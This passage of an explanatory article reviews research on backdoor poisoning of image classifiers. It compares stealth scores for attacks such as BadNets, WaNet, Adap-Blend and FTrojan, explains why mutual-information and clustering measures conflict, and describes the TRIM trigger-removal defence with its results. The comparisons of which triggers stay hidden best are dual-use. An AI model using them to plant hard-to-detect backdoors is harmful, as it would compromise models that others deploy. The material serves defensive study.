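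Feature rankings also vary with the type of network. Rankings on VGG16, another convolutional network, had a correlation of 0.73 with those on ResNet18. For a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the correlation was only 0.35. Some of the difference again comes from attacks that failed, since BppAttack succeeded 3.47% of the time on the transformer and WaNet 22.12%.

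### Counting information instead

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind Refool) proposed a different stealth score, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it between an image and its features, and between the features and the model's prediction. The first value is low if the features of a poisoned frog image retain only the fact that it has a trigger.

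Their score compares the target class with the average of the other classes:

$$\text{score}=\text{average of }\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\,|I_{\text{image}}-\bar I_{\text{image}}|+|I_{\text{prediction}}-\bar I_{\text{prediction}}|\,\bigr)$$

I is the mutual information for the target class, and the bar marks the average for the other classes. The average covers several stages of training and three groups of images in the target class: clean, poisoned and all. A lower score means the target class looks more normal.

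On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned for the dirty-label attacks, the visible BadNets patch had the best score, 0.2820. WaNet scored 0.3995, a blended pattern 0.4438 and Adap-Blend 0.4742. FTrojan, with a PSNR of over 40 dB, was worst at 0.5498. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the patch quickly but still processes the rest of the picture, whereas with a blended pattern it keeps little besides the trigger.

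Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack scored slightly better than the patch with fewer poisoned images (0.4648 against 0.4799) and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (0.4926 against 0.5318). These comparisons aren't quite fair, because clean-label attacks poison a share of the target class rather than a share of the whole training set.

Four attacks appear in both studies, and the results conflict. Liu and colleagues rank them, from best hidden to worst, as BadNets, WaNet, the blended pattern and Adap-Blend. In Tajalli and colleagues' parameter column, the order is reversed, except that BadNets and WaNet tie for last. In their feature column, Adap-Blend is best and BadNets is worst.

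The likely reason is that mutual information measures how much information the features contain, not where they lie. Two clusters can hold equally varied images and still be far apart. Liu and colleagues describe BadNets as blending smoothly into the model, but their plots show its poisoned images in separate clusters throughout training. A clustering defence could exploit that separation regardless of the mutual information score. Both studies do agree that a good similarity score is a poor guide to what happens inside the model.

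### Finding the trigger and painting over it

Some defences try to remove the trigger from each input. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes TRIM, which needs only the model's answers. A general-purpose program first divides the image into regions. TRIM then paints over one region at a time with plausible content and has the model classify the result. If the answer changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the marked regions in the original image and uses the model's new answer.

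TRIM skips regions larger than a quarter of the image because covering the main object would also change the answer. It keeps a record of the regions it has checked to save time, since the better of its two painting methods takes almost six seconds per region.

The main experiments used triggers of three by three pixels and five attacks on each dataset:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
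|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |
| ImageNet-10 | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% | 76.81% |

The first ImageNet-10 figure is low because one attack didn't work even without a defence. Its success rate was 10.46%, about chance for ten classes. Leaving it out raises the average before the defence to about 95% and hardly changes the average afterwards.

TRIM also handled two patches in one image and a trigger split into several parts, reducing the attack success rate to 3.45% and 2.03%, respectively. It was least effective against triggers that vary with the input, against which 16.34% of attacks still succeeded. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such triggers are harder to isolate and rarely match a region TRIM has encountered before.

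The main TRIM experiments don't cover WaNet, ISSBA, FTrojan or Poison Ink, whose changes extend across much or all of the picture. TRIM would probably work poorly against these attacks, because painting over one small region leaves most of the trigger in place. Covering the edges in Poison Ink images had limited success in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mention defences that check training images for mismatches between visual and linguistic information before training begins. Such a check could replace the curator's search for wrong labels, but it would miss clean-label poison.
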